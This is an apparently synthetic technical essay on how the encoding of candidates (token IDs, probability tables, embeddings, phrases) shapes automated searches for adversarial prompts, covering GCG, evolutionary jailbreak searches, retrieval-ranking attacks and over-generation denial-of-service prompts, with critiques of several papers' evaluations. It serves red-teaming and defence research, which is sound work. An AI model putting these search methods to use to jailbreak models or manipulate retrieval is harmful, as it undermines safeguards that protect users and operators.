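# How the encoding of candidates affects automated searches for adversarial prompts

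## What the search looks for and what an encoding is

In automated red-teaming, a program searches for inputs that make a language model misbehave, such as by ignoring its instructions or repeating something from its training data. Most such programs change only a short part of the prompt, called the trigger, which is often at the end. During the search, the program may store the trigger as a list of whole numbers, a table of probabilities, a set of vectors, a short code or text. The encoding is this form together with the rule that turns it into model input. It matters because it determines which triggers the program can reach in one step from the current one.

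*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents an open-source toolbox of search algorithms, lists several reasons defenders run these searches: stress-testing new defences, adversarial training (further training on the triggers found, to make the model resist them), detecting backdoors planted during training, and auditing what a model has memorised. Ben-Tov and Sharif also argue that testing a defence only against weak searches gives its developer a false sense of security. They still consider human testers a strong baseline, but describe their work as laborious and hard to scale.

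### Tokens, embeddings and one-hot vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments or single characters. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. It commonly has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries, each with a number called its token ID. How a word is split can depend on its position. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer keeps "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence but splits it into "Any" and "how" at the start.

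Token IDs are only labels, so token 4,000 has no more in common with token 4,001 than with token 12. The model therefore looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of real numbers that it learned in training. *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, gives the example of "thanks for all the", which might become the IDs 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model takes the rows with those numbers from its embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, each row held 512 numbers.

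A one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for one token and 0 for the rest. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives that token's row, the same result as the lookup. Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens, *red*, *blue*, *green* and *stop*, with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 1). The one-hot vector for *blue* is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the product is (0, 1). The multiplication also works for vectors that aren't one-hot. The vector (0, ½, ½, 0) gives (1, 1½), a point halfway between *blue* and *green* that matches no token, so nobody could type it. Some encodings store such points.

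The model outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write a reply, the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### The loss and the size of the search

To rank triggers, the search needs a number. The usual choice is to fix a target output in advance and measure how improbable it is, given the trigger. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, on this objective. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, call it the token-forcing loss:

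$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\,(t_i \mid C(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the trigger, *C(x)* is the whole input with the trigger in place, and *t₁* to *t_T* are the tokens of the target. Each term uses the probability of one target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. The minus sign makes the loss positive, and a lower loss means the trigger is closer to forcing the target.

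If the target is the word "blue" and that word is one token, the loss is 4.61 when its probability under the model is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1. For a target of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the losses add up to 0.92, which is the negative logarithm of their product, 0.4.

*Claudini* also has a harmless task that many searches can share. The target is ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the trigger has fifteen, and the model receives no other input. A random sequence has no meaning for a search to exploit, so the loss reached reflects the quality of the search. The task is solvable because the trigger has room for both the target and a request to repeat it. (In *Claudini*, AI agents write the search algorithms, and only the agent running GPT-5.5 discovered this approach.) A search that ends with a high loss has therefore probably missed a good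 trigger that exists.

Good triggers are hard to find because there are so many triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, and 20 free positions, there are 32,000²⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰. Yet no trigger is far from any other. Changing one token at a time leads from any trigger to any other in at most 20 steps, and a given trigger has only 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 neighbours that differ from it in a single token. (Allow two changes at once and the figure rises to about 195 billion.)

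Ideally, a search would score all 639,980 neighbours at each step and move to the best one. Zou and colleagues reject this as infeasible because each score requires a run of the model and the search needs many steps. Practical searches typically score several hundred candidates per step, on the order of one neighbour in a thousand. A search's success therefore depends heavily on which neighbours it tries and on what counts as a neighbour.

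### The three parts of an encoding

An encoding consists of a set of stored candidates, a decoding map that turns each stored candidate into the tokens or text the model receives, and a set of moves that lead from one stored candidate to others. A stored candidate's neighbourhood is the set of candidates one move away. If *s* is a stored candidate and *D* is the decoding map, the goal is to minimise the loss of *D(s)*, but the search can change only *s*.

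Two searches can cover the same sixteen two-token triggers from the toy vocabulary but move between them differently. One stores a list of token numbers, such as (2, 3) for *blue green*, and each move replaces one number. Each trigger then has six neighbours, and every move changes the text. The other stores two rows of four probabilities and decodes by taking the most probable token in each row. Each move shifts all eight numbers a little. If the first row is (0, 0.51, 0.49, 0), a tiny shift can turn *blue* into *green*, but if it is (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0), it may take many small shifts to change the token. Two properties describe this difference. Locality is the degree to which small changes to the stored candidate make small changes to the input. Redundancy is present when several stored candidates decode to the same input.

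"Encoding" is a standard term in evolutionary computation, where algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation, recombination and selection. The encoding is the data structure that the designer chooses for mutation and recombination to operate on. *When Large Language Models Meet Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares this choice with the way a language model represents tokens, as one-hot vectors multiplied by an embedding matrix, and states that both kinds of encoding guarantee a one-to-one mapping. This is true of one-hot vectors but not of every encoding a trigger search might use, as the table of probabilities has just shown.

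Four other ingredients of a search are easy to confuse with the encoding:

- the objective, which assigns a score to each decoded input
- the selection rule, which decides which of the scored candidates the search keeps
- the starting point
- the level of access to the model.

A researcher could change any of these without changing the encoding, but in practice several tend to change together. Ben-Tov and Sharif complain that published methods report improvements over one another under different models, settings and add-ons, which leaves the contribution of the search algorithm unclear. Their toolbox helps by separating a search into model, loss, optimizer and inputs. However, their "optimizer" still combines the encoding with the selection rule, and a fair test of encodings would have to separate the two.

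The other ingredients have large effects. Zou and colleagues report that AutoPrompt, an earlier method, made a model produce an exact target string in 25% of cases, against 88% for GCG. Both methods store a list of tokens and change one token per step. They differ mainly in that AutoPrompt chooses a position before looking for a replacement, whereas GCG compares replacements across all positions. The gap of 63 percentage points therefore arose with the same stored form and the same decoding map. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the algorithm fixed and varied one other ingredient at a time. Changing the target text raised the resulting triggers' median success on unseen requests by more than half, and starting from a hand-written trigger instead of random tokens more than doubled it. Researchers who introduce a new encoding and a better starting point together could easily credit the encoding with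 the whole gain.

### What access each encoding needs

White-box access means access to the model's weights and gradients. A gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Black-box access means having neither, though some black-box testers can see the probabilities of output tokens as well as the reply.

The encodings differ in what they require:

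- A list of token IDs needs only a score for each candidate, plus gradients if the search uses them to choose its swaps.
- A table of probabilities holds a weight for every vocabulary entry at every position, and normally needs gradients and a model that accepts vectors in place of tokens.
- A set of embedding vectors drops the vocabulary during the search and stores the vectors themselves, with the same needs.
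- A short latent code is a handful of numbers that a fixed rule or a second model expands into a full candidate, and it needs whatever access the expanded form needs.
- Plain text, changed by editing rules or by another language model, needs only the ability to send a prompt and score what comes back.

These requirements are usual but not strict. Wang and colleagues point out that evolutionary algorithms can search over embeddings as well as tokens, without gradients in either case. An evolutionary search over embeddings still needs a model that accepts vectors as input, which public chat services don't normally offer. Token IDs are a smaller problem with these services. The tester has to convert them to text, which the service's tokenizer may split differently.

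Ben-Tov and Sharif stress that the objective adds its own requirements. The token-forcing loss uses the probability of every target token, so even a gradient-free search cannot compute it from replies alone. A tester who sees only replies needs another score, such as a second model's rating of each reply.

### Loss reached and attack success

The loss measures how probable one particular output is, while the attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the trigger produces the intended behaviour, as scored by a stated judge. A trigger can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, even when the behaviour is as simple as saying "blue".

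Suppose the model always writes its most probable token. One trigger gives "blue" a probability of 0.45 and "red" 0.50, so the loss is 0.80 and the attack fails. Another trigger gives "blue" only 0.20, but no other token gets more than 0.15. The loss is 1.61, twice as high, and the attack succeeds. The disagreement disappears once the loss is low enough. Below 0.69 the probability of the whole target exceeds one half, which means that each of its tokens has a probability above one half when its turn comes, and the model must write the target in full. Further reductions in loss then make no difference to the outcome. (If the model draws its tokens at random, success is itself a matter of probability, and further reductions do still help.)

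A second gap lies between the target and the behaviour it stands for. Testers often use the opening words of a compliant reply as the target, expecting the model to continue in the same vein. This can fail when the target is a single word such as "sure". Zou and colleagues give the example of a trigger that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, which makes "sure" more probable but doesn't lead the model to answer the request. To avoid this, they used a longer target that also restates the request. They also report target strings and behaviours separately, and on Vicuna, an open model, GCG produced 88 of 100 exact strings and 99 of 100 behaviours.

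An attack's success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the judge, the rule that decides which replies count as successes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty listed phrases. Most are refusals such as "I cannot", but the list also includes "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule counts gibberish as a success, and it counts a fully compliant reply as a failure if the reply mentions that something is illegal.

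Still, the loss has some use as a guide. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search algorithms against four models and ranked the algorithms both by the loss they reached and by the scores a separate model, trained for the purpose, gave the replies. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). The loss ranking agreed even more closely, at 0.96, with the word overlap between the target and the model's reply. These figures compare averages over many runs. They support using the loss to decide which algorithm searches better, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a given trigger with a given loss will work.

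## Why some encodings are easier to search than others

Researchers in evolutionary computation have compared encodings since at least the 1980s, and their ideas carry over to trigger searches. They call the stored candidate the genotype and its decoded form the phenotype. If a search stores a table of probabilities, the table is the genotype and the tokens the model receives are the phenotype. Rothlauf's *Representations for Genetic and Evolutionary Algorithms* bases its theory on the redundancy, locality and scaling of encodings. Scaling is how much more some parts of a genotype matter than others, as the first digit of a number matters more than the last.

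Rothlauf's measure of locality needs a distance between genotypes, *d^g*, and a distance between phenotypes, *d^p*. It takes every pair of genotypes that are as close as two genotypes can be, and adds up how much further apart their phenotypes are than the minimum:

$$d_m = \sum_{d^g(x,y)\,=\,d^g_{\min}} \left| d^p(x,y) - d^p_{\min} \right|$$

The best score is 0, and higher scores mean lower locality. A second measure, distance distortion, is the average of |*d^p* − *d^g*| over all pairs, near or far. It is meant for recombination, which mixes two candidates and can change many positions at once.

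### Seven and eight in binary and Gray code

Suppose a search stores each whole number from 0 to 15 as four bits and can only flip one bit at a time. In plain binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so getting from one to the other takes four flips. Gray code assigns the same sixteen strings in a different order, so that consecutive numbers always differ in one bit. In the most common version, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100.

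*An analysis of the locality of binary representations in genetic and evolutionary algorithms* proves that Gray code and plain binary have equal locality by Rothlauf's measure at every length, and that no other one-to-one encoding of these numbers does better. With four bits, both score 88, or an average change of 3.75 per flip. Gray code's short steps are offset by some very long ones. One flip takes 0 (0000) to 15 (1000), while in plain binary no flip changes the number by more than 8.

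Yet the two encodings perform differently. The same paper repeats an experiment of Rothlauf's in which the search looks for a target five-bit number, and a candidate's score falls by one for each step away from the target. The search flips one random bit at a time and occasionally accepts a worse result, but less often as time goes on. With 31 as the target, both encodings do equally well. With 15 as the target, Gray code always succeeds, but about 40% of the plain binary runs get stuck at 16. In binary, 16 is 10000, and one flip leads to 0, 17, 18, 20 or 24, which are all further from 15 than 16 is. In Gray code, some flip always leads one step closer to the target, so the search doesn't get stuck.

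The paper also tests a Gray code with deliberately low locality and an encoding built to have the lowest possible locality. In the runs below, the search flips each bit with a one-in-five chance, so several can change at once, and it keeps only improvements.

| Encoding (5 bits) | Average change per flip | Mean generations to reach 31 | Mean generations to reach 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary | 6.2 | 17.5 | 103.6 |
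| Standard Gray | 6.2 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| Low-locality Gray | 8.35 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| Lowest possible locality | 16 | 184.8 | 124.8 |

The encoding with the lowest locality is slowest in both columns, so locality matters. But it can't explain the difference between the first two rows, where locality is equal and the ranking depends on the target. Locality is an average over all moves, whereas a search needs only one good move from its current position. The number of places where a search can get stuck doesn't fully explain the results either. With 29 as the target, plain binary has three such places, yet the one-flip search reached the target every time.

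Distance distortion is even less useful here. For 11-bit numbers, it is 677.497 in plain binary and 677.502 in Gray code. Two numbers can be up to 2,047 apart, but their strings can be only 11 flips apart, so the numeric distance almost entirely determines the result whatever the encoding.

Redundancy, where several strings represent the same candidate, also affects the search. A unary encoding stores a number as the count of 1s in a string, so flipping any bit changes the number by exactly one and locality is perfect. But covering 0 to 15 takes 15 bits, so 32,768 strings represent only sixteen numbers. One string represents 0 and 6,435 represent 8, so random flips tend to move the number towards the middle of the range. According to the paper, which cites Rothlauf, searches typically do worse with unary encoding than with non-redundant encodings.

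### Token IDs are labels

Applying these measures to triggers requires a way to measure the distance between two triggers. The simplest is to count the positions at which their tokens differ. By that count, a list of token IDs in which each move swaps one token scores a perfect 0 for both locality and distance distortion, at least if the model receives the IDs directly. The score follows from how the distance is defined, so it is weak evidence that the encoding will be easy to search. For example, swapping "always" for "never" changes only one token but reverses an instruction.

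An encoding of numbers can preserve or break their order. The order of token IDs is arbitrary, so adding 1 to an ID has no fixed meaning. The relabelling test is a thought experiment that shows whether a search wrongly depends on this order. Every token gets a new number, and the model's tables are rearranged to match, so the model treats every text exactly as before. If the search no longer makes the same moves between texts with the same probabilities, it depends on the order.

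Renumbering the tokens doesn't affect a search that replaces a token with one drawn at random from the vocabulary. Its probability of moving from *blue green* to *red green*, for example, stays the same. A search that adds or subtracts token IDs is affected, because its moves depend on an arbitrary numbering.

Differential evolution is a good example because it can pass or fail. Storn and Price published it in 1997 for problems with continuous variables. To create a new candidate, it takes three existing ones, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes

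$$m = a + F\,(b - c)$$

where *F* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The algorithm then mixes *m* with a fourth candidate, position by position, and keeps the result if its score is no worse than the fourth candidate's. The idea is that the differences between candidates indicate useful directions and step sizes. If the candidates are far apart the steps are large, and as the candidates converge the steps shrink.

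In the toy vocabulary, *red*, *blue*, *green* and *stop* are numbered 1 to 4. If *F* = 1 and the parents are *a* = *blue*, *b* = *stop* and *c* = *green*, arithmetic on IDs gives 2 + (4 − 3) = 3, so the child is *green*. If *red* and *blue* swap numbers, the same parents give 1 + (4 − 3) = 2, so the child is *red*, even though the model hasn't changed.

Arithmetic on embeddings does not depend on the numbering, because each token keeps its embedding when its number changes. In the toy example, *m* is (0, 1) + (−1, 1) − (2, 2) = (−3, 0), and the nearest token is *stop* under either numbering. Passing the test does not show that a step between embeddings leads to a better trigger.

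In *DeRAG*, Wang and Yu (2025) apply differential evolution to a few tokens added to a search query. They attack the component that retrieves documents for a language model, aiming to push a chosen wrong document up the ranking. Each candidate is a fixed-length list of tokens. To do the subtraction in each generation, the program converts the tokens to numbers, computes *m* and converts the result to the nearest valid tokens. In their general description, Wang and Yu say these numbers may be "an embedding or an integer index". They present the two options as interchangeable, although the relabelling test shows that they produce very different algorithms.

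Their worked example uses embeddings, with 768 numbers per token. Parent *a* contains the token "phantom". The program adds half the difference between two other embeddings to the embedding of "phantom", and the token nearest the result is still "phantom". The step was too small to reach a different token, so the arithmetic only copied one of the parent's tokens. If this happens often, the algorithm is in effect reshuffling tokens already in the population.

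*DeRAG*'s results don't show whether the arithmetic helps. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, five-token additions brought the wrong document into the top ten for 46.9% of queries, compared with 11.5% for random additions. But the evolutionary search averaged 1,256 iterations, while the random baseline averaged 32. A fairer comparison would give a search with random swaps the same number of iterations.

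### Interaction between positions

Differential evolution and most genetic algorithms also recombine candidates, taking some positions from one parent and the rest from another. Recombination works best when each position contributes to the score independently. When the effect of one position depends on what is in another, biologists and computer scientists speak of epistasis. For two possible changes to a trigger, it can be written as

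$$I = L_{11} - L_{10} - L_{01} + L_{00}$$

where *L₀₀* is the loss with neither change, *L₁₀* and *L₀₁* are the losses with one of them and *L₁₁* is the loss with both. If *I* is zero, the effects simply add up.

Suppose that *red red* and *blue blue* both have a loss of 1, and *red blue* and *blue red* both have a loss of 4. Starting from *red red*, changing either word to *blue* raises the loss by 3, but changing both leaves it at 1, so *I* = 1 − 4 − 4 + 1 = −6. If a search recombines the two good triggers by taking one word from each, both possible children have a loss of 4. A genetic algorithm on token lists runs this risk every time it crosses two triggers, because recombination can break up the word combinations that gave the parents their low losses.

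The amount of epistasis depends on the encoding as well as the problem. When the target is 31, plain binary has none, because each bit adds a fixed amount to the number when it changes from 0 to 1, whatever the other bits are. In Gray code, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 raises the number from 0 to 1 if the string was 0000, but lowers it from 3 to 2 if the string was 0010. A search using Gray code sometimes has to flip a bit and later flip it back, which *An analysis of the locality of binary representations in genetic and evolutionary algorithms* gives as the reason Gray code took longer to reach 31. The paper also cites evidence that Gray code interferes with recombination, and that plain binary can do better when recombination is the only source of new candidates.

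### How much each token matters

Two experiments on language models measured how far a finished trigger depends on its individual tokens. At first sight they disagree.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started from ordinary prompts such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." They sampled 100 replies to each prompt, then used GCG to find another prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. The new prompts were mostly garbled but affected the model in much the same way as the originals. Some of their tokens were clearly related to the original prompt. Others looked like noise, so one might expect that they could be removed.

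To test this, they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token, at each of the first six positions of 100 prompts. They measured the effect as a KL divergence, which is zero if the model's distribution of replies stays the same and grows as it changes. In general, a replacement changed more in the garbled prompts than in the originals. In the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models, very few tokens of the garbled prompts could be replaced without any effect. (They present these results as histograms, without averages.)

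In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that a trigger can do without. Their method multiplies the token embedding at each position by an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and adds a penalty that pushes the weights down. It deletes a token if its weight falls below a threshold, and restores the token if the deletion raised the loss. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, with 50 requests that the models are meant to refuse.

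With GCG as the underlying search, the program removed an average of 4.1% of a 20-token trigger (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token trigger (a little over two tokens). The largest reported reduction was from 30 tokens to 18, or 40%. Averaged over the three models, the attack success rate stayed at 77% for the 20-token triggers and fell from 81% to 78% for the 30-token triggers. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases.

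I don't think these results conflict, because the experiments differ in several ways:

- Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens in a finished prompt, whereas Mask-GCG deletes tokens during the search, so that later swaps can make up for the loss.
- They tested the first six positions regardless of importance, whereas Mask-GCG picks out the tokens that seem to matter least.
- KL divergence registers any change in the distribution of replies, whereas the attack success rate changes only if a reply crosses the line between refusal and non-refusal.

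Mask-GCG found that more than nine in ten tokens were worth keeping. The 30-token figure may overstate how much redundancy a search produces by itself, since Mu and colleagues padded those triggers with exclamation marks. And 50 requests are too few to rule out that removing tokens lowers the success rate. On Llama-2-13B-Chat with 20 tokens, the rate fell from 74% to 66%, but the confidence intervals, roughly 62–86% and 53–79%, are wide enough to allow either no loss or a large one.

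Neither experiment measures epistasis. Every token could have a large effect and still contribute independently of the others. To detect an interaction, a tester would have to change two tokens separately and then together, as in the formula for *I*.

Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of original prompts and their garbled counterparts. Shuffling changed the effect of the original prompt more than that of the garbled one in nearly all pairs on the Pythia models and 97% of pairs on Phi-2, but in only 25% of pairs on Mistral. There was no clear difference on Vicuna. On some models, then, a garbled prompt's effect depends comparatively little on the order of its tokens. This would help a search that moves tokens around, but it doesn't show that half of one trigger will work with half of another.

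### The argument for high locality

The case for preferring encodings with high locality can be set out as follows:

1. Each move of the search makes a small change to the stored candidate.
2. If the encoding has high locality, small changes to the stored candidate make small changes to the input.
3. Inputs that are close together have similar losses.
4. Therefore the neighbours of a good candidate tend to be good, and some are likely to be better.
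5. A search that tries neighbours and keeps the best can therefore work its way down to a low loss, and an encoding with higher locality makes this easier.

The first premise describes the search and the second describes the encoding. The third is about the model and the objective, so no choice of encoding can make it true. If inputs that differ in one token had unrelated losses, searching with a perfectly local encoding would be no better than picking triggers at random. If the losses were deceptive, meaning that improvements led away from the best trigger, high locality would make the search worse. *An analysis of the locality of binary representations* quotes Rothlauf as writing that low locality makes easy problems harder and difficult problems easier. He prefers high locality because he assumes that most real problems are easy for a search that makes small changes.

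The evidence on the third premise is mixed for triggers. GCG's success with single-token changes would be very surprising if neighbouring triggers had unrelated losses. But the replacement test of Melamed and colleagues suggests that the loss changes more sharply around an optimised prompt than around an ordinary one, so single-token changes may be small steps early in a search and large ones near the end. The test is only suggestive, because it measured the change in replies rather than in loss, and it replaced tokens with an unknown-token marker, which is a cruder substitute than the ones a search would choose.

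The fourth premise also doesn't follow from the third. The numbers 15 and 16 are adjacent and have nearly the same score, but in plain binary a search can't get from 16 to 15 by flipping one bit. For an encoding to be easy to search, the search must also be able to move directly between similar inputs. Rothlauf's measure covers only the converse, whether candidates one move apart decode to similar inputs.

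The right amount of locality can also depend on how long the search runs. *An analysis of the locality of binary representations in genetic and evolutionary algorithms* includes one comparison in which the encoding with the lowest possible locality clearly outperformed plain binary early on, and plain binary caught up only after about 400 generations. Long jumps help before the search has found a promising region, but later they mostly make candidates worse. A tester with a small budget might therefore want a less local encoding, or larger moves, than one who can run a longer search.

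### No free lunch

Averaged over all possible objectives, every search that never tests the same candidate twice performs equally well (Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, 1997). This is a more general reason to doubt that one encoding could be best for every objective.

If an encoding affects a search only through the order in which it tests triggers, no encoding has an advantage when averaged over all possible objectives. Suppose there are three triggers and each has either a high or a low loss, which makes eight possible objectives. Whichever trigger the search tests first has a low loss in four of the eight. In the four where its loss is high, whichever trigger comes next has a low loss in two. The last trigger has a low loss in one of the remaining two objectives, and in the other no trigger does. These counts are the same for every order.

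However, the average includes every objective, and in almost all of them the loss of one trigger can't be used to predict the loss of any other. A language model's loss isn't drawn at random from these objectives. The model computes it from embeddings and weights learned from text, and GCG's results show that it has patterns a search can use. The theorem therefore allows one encoding to be better than another for language models, or for one model and one kind of target. It rules out arguing that an encoding is better in general, without any assumption about the objective.

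Liepins and Vose pointed out in 1990 that every objective has encodings that make it trivial to optimize. For example, if all possible triggers were numbered from lowest loss to highest, a search could reach the best one by subtracting 1 at each step. But constructing this encoding requires already knowing the loss of every trigger. A practical encoding has to rely on something easier to compute that is related to the loss, such as the gradient or the similarity of embeddings, and only experiments on real models can show how close the relation is.

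## Evolving lists of tokens, phrases and whole prompts

An evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so it suits testers who can't see gradients. Mutation changes one parent, and crossover recombines two. The stored unit determines what these operators can do. A mutation swaps one token if the unit is a token ID, or several words if it is a phrase. If the unit is a whole prompt, a language model can rewrite all of it in one step.

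### One generation on token IDs

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, evolve fixed-length lists of token IDs. Each candidate has 20, 40 or 60 tokens, which the program initially draws at random from the vocabulary. The program adds the same trigger to many different requests and looks for one that works on all of them. Because it sees only the replies, it replaces the token-forcing loss with a score from a separate embedding model, which turns each reply and its target text into vectors. The fitness is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

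$$f(x) = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(E(M(q_i, x)),\; E(t_i)\big)$$

Here *M(qᵢ, x)* is the model's reply to request *qᵢ* with trigger *x* added, *tᵢ* is the target text, *E* is the embedding model and *c* is the number of requests in the sample. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this score can differ between two failed replies, so the search can still select among triggers that fail.

Suppose the target reply is "blue" and each trigger has four tokens from the toy vocabulary, numbered 1 to 4 as before. The fitness values below are invented.

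| Stored list | Trigger | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 4 | *blue blue red stop* | 0.71 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | *red blue stop green* | 0.62 |
| 4, 1, 2, 2 | *stop red blue blue* | 0.55 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | *green green red red* | 0.30 |
| 3, 4, 4, 1 | *green stop stop red* | 0.18 |

The program first copies the best fifth of the population, here one trigger, into the next generation unchanged, which is called elitism. To choose a parent, it draws two triggers at random and takes the fitter one. If the two are always different, the best trigger wins 40% of these tournaments and the worst never wins.

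Suppose the tournaments pick the second and third triggers. One-point crossover cuts both at the same random place and swaps their ends. A cut in the middle gives *red blue blue blue* and *stop red stop green*. Mutation then replaces tokens at random positions with random tokens, so the first child might become *green blue blue blue*. The program repeats these steps until it has five triggers again, scores them and starts the next generation.

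Crossover can't put a token in a position where neither parent had it. With a population of ten, each position starts with at most ten different tokens, so crossover alone can reach at most 10²⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token triggers. Reaching any other trigger requires mutation. A mutation that picks one of the 20 positions and one of 32,000 tokens at random has a 1 in 640,000 chance of making any particular swap.

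Crossover is also less likely to separate neighbouring tokens than distant ones. A 20-token trigger can be cut in 19 places, and only one of those cuts separates a given pair of neighbours, while all of them separate the first token from the last. Where there is epistasis, good combinations are therefore more likely to survive if their tokens are close together.

Lapid and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B-chat, using 70% of a set of harmful requests for the search and 30% for the test. With the best of three embedding models, the average success rate was 95.5% on Vicuna and 98.7% on LLaMA-2, compared with 0.6% and 16.3% without a trigger. However, they had told the models to open with one set phrase if they knew the answer and another if they didn't, and they counted a reply as a success if it contained the first phrase and no listed refusal. The search therefore only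 had to make the model switch from one prescribed opening to the other. One success printed in the paper opens with the first phrase and then gives what looks like advice on crop pests.

The results also suggest that this was an easy target. Averaged over all embedding models and trigger lengths, success on Vicuna was 94.8% with a population of 10 and 94.7% with a population of 30, although the larger population used 150,000 queries and the smaller one 50,000. Triggers of 20 tokens did slightly better than triggers of 60 (96.2% against 94.4%). The smallest searches started from random tokens and scored at most 1,000 triggers each. Either the fitness function guided the search very well or triggers that pass this test are common. Scoring 1,000 random triggers would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the only comparison is with no trigger.

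### A restricted alphabet

A search over token lists can also draw its tokens from a smaller set. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes EOGen, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a model write far too much, which wastes computing time and can slow a service for other users. EOGen uses prompts of three to seven tokens and allows only tokens that consist of plain letters and appear in an English word list.

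If 5,000 tokens of a 32,000-token vocabulary passed such a filter, the number of five-token prompts would fall by a factor of about 11,000. The filter excludes numbers, punctuation, code symbols, other scripts and most word fragments. It checks tokens one by one, so it doesn't guarantee readable prompts. Tokens that lack a leading space run together when decoded, and the words may not form a sentence.

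EOGen keeps the better half of its population each generation and fills the other half with children, by one-point crossover and random replacement of tokens. Its score is

$$R = L - 2\ell - 5\,(B - i)$$

where *L* is the length of the reply, *ℓ* the length of the prompt, *B* the maximum reply length and *i* the position at which the model ends its reply. The last term drops out if the model never ends it. Manu and colleagues then ran each saved prompt ten times and divided the reply length by the model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once. The table gives the mean ratio and, in brackets, the share of replies at least twice as long as the window.

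| Prompts | Phi-3 mini | LLaMA-2 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved by EOGen | 1.39 (25.2%) | 0.47 (4.5%) | 0.49 (7.7%) |
| Random words, 3–7 per prompt | 0.51 (5.2%) | 0.42 (4.6%) | 0.50 (5.8%) |
| Handwritten request never to stop | 0.96 (9.4%) | 0.40 (2.1%) | 0.19 (0.9%) |
| Ordinary instructions | 0.27 (1.0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.24 (1.2%) |

EOGen beat all the baselines on Phi-3, but random words did about as well on LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek. Manu and colleagues nonetheless write that EOGen beats all the baselines on all three models. Random words also produced much longer replies than ordinary instructions on every model. On LLaMA-2, most of the effect seems to come from giving the model a few unconnected words, and evolution added little. One possible reason is that the LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek models are base models, which continue a text and have not been trained when to end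 an answer.

EOGen may also have selected prompts that produced a long reply by chance, because reply length varies from run to run and it scores a prompt on a single reply each time. During the search, it archived prompts whose reply ran past 8,192 tokens, twice the context window of these models. If the tested prompts came from this archive, as seems likely, each had already produced at least one such reply. Yet on LLaMA-2 they did so again in only 4.5% of runs, no more often than random words did. Scoring each prompt on several replies would make chance selections less likely, but it would leave fewer queries for new prompts.

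To test the filter, Manu and colleagues ran the search on LLaMA-2 with almost the whole vocabulary. The results were mixed. Without the filter, the mean ratio rose from 0.47 to 0.59 and the share of replies longer than the context window rose from 17.4% to 29.3%, but the share at least twice as long as the window fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Manu and colleagues conclude that removing the filter "substantially weakens" the attack. However, the unrestricted search also ran for 200 generations instead of 500, so the comparison can't show whether the filter helps.

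A second test, which removed the penalty on prompt length, has the same flaw. The mean ratio fell to 0.36, and Manu and colleagues infer that the penalty stabilises the search. But an extra prompt token lowers the score by only two points, while each extra token the model generates before ending adds six. The penalty can hardly have mattered when scores were in the tens of thousands. The ratio more likely fell because the run lasted only 101 generations.

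They also trained a small neural network to write prompts of up to 64 tokens, again from mostly English-like tokens. On LLaMA-2, 36.0% of replies were at least twice as long as the context window, compared with 3.4% when an untrained network generated the prompts. This gain came from the search rule, since prompt length and target model were the same in both cases. The untrained network's replies still averaged 0.91 times the context window, about double EOGen's average, so a longer prompt may be enough to lengthen replies on this model.

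### Phrases, token blocks and grammars

A search can also assemble prompts from ready-made pieces. In *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, the pieces have four types: phrases, blocks of tokens, separators and target instructions. Each candidate is a small program that puts pieces on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed, and joins them into a prompt. For a harmless target, a program might combine the phrase "answer in one word", a line break and the block *blue green*. Because the pieces have types, a search can, for example, swap one separator for another without changing the prompt's structure.

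When a token block repeatedly scores well, the search adds it to the pool as a new named phrase, so a single mutation can insert the whole block. The chance of drawing a particular three-token block at random from a pool of 5,000 tokens is 1 in 125 billion, compared with 1 in 40 when the block is one of 40 named phrases and the search picks among them at random. Crossover between pieces also can't split the phrase, which protects combinations of tokens that only work together.

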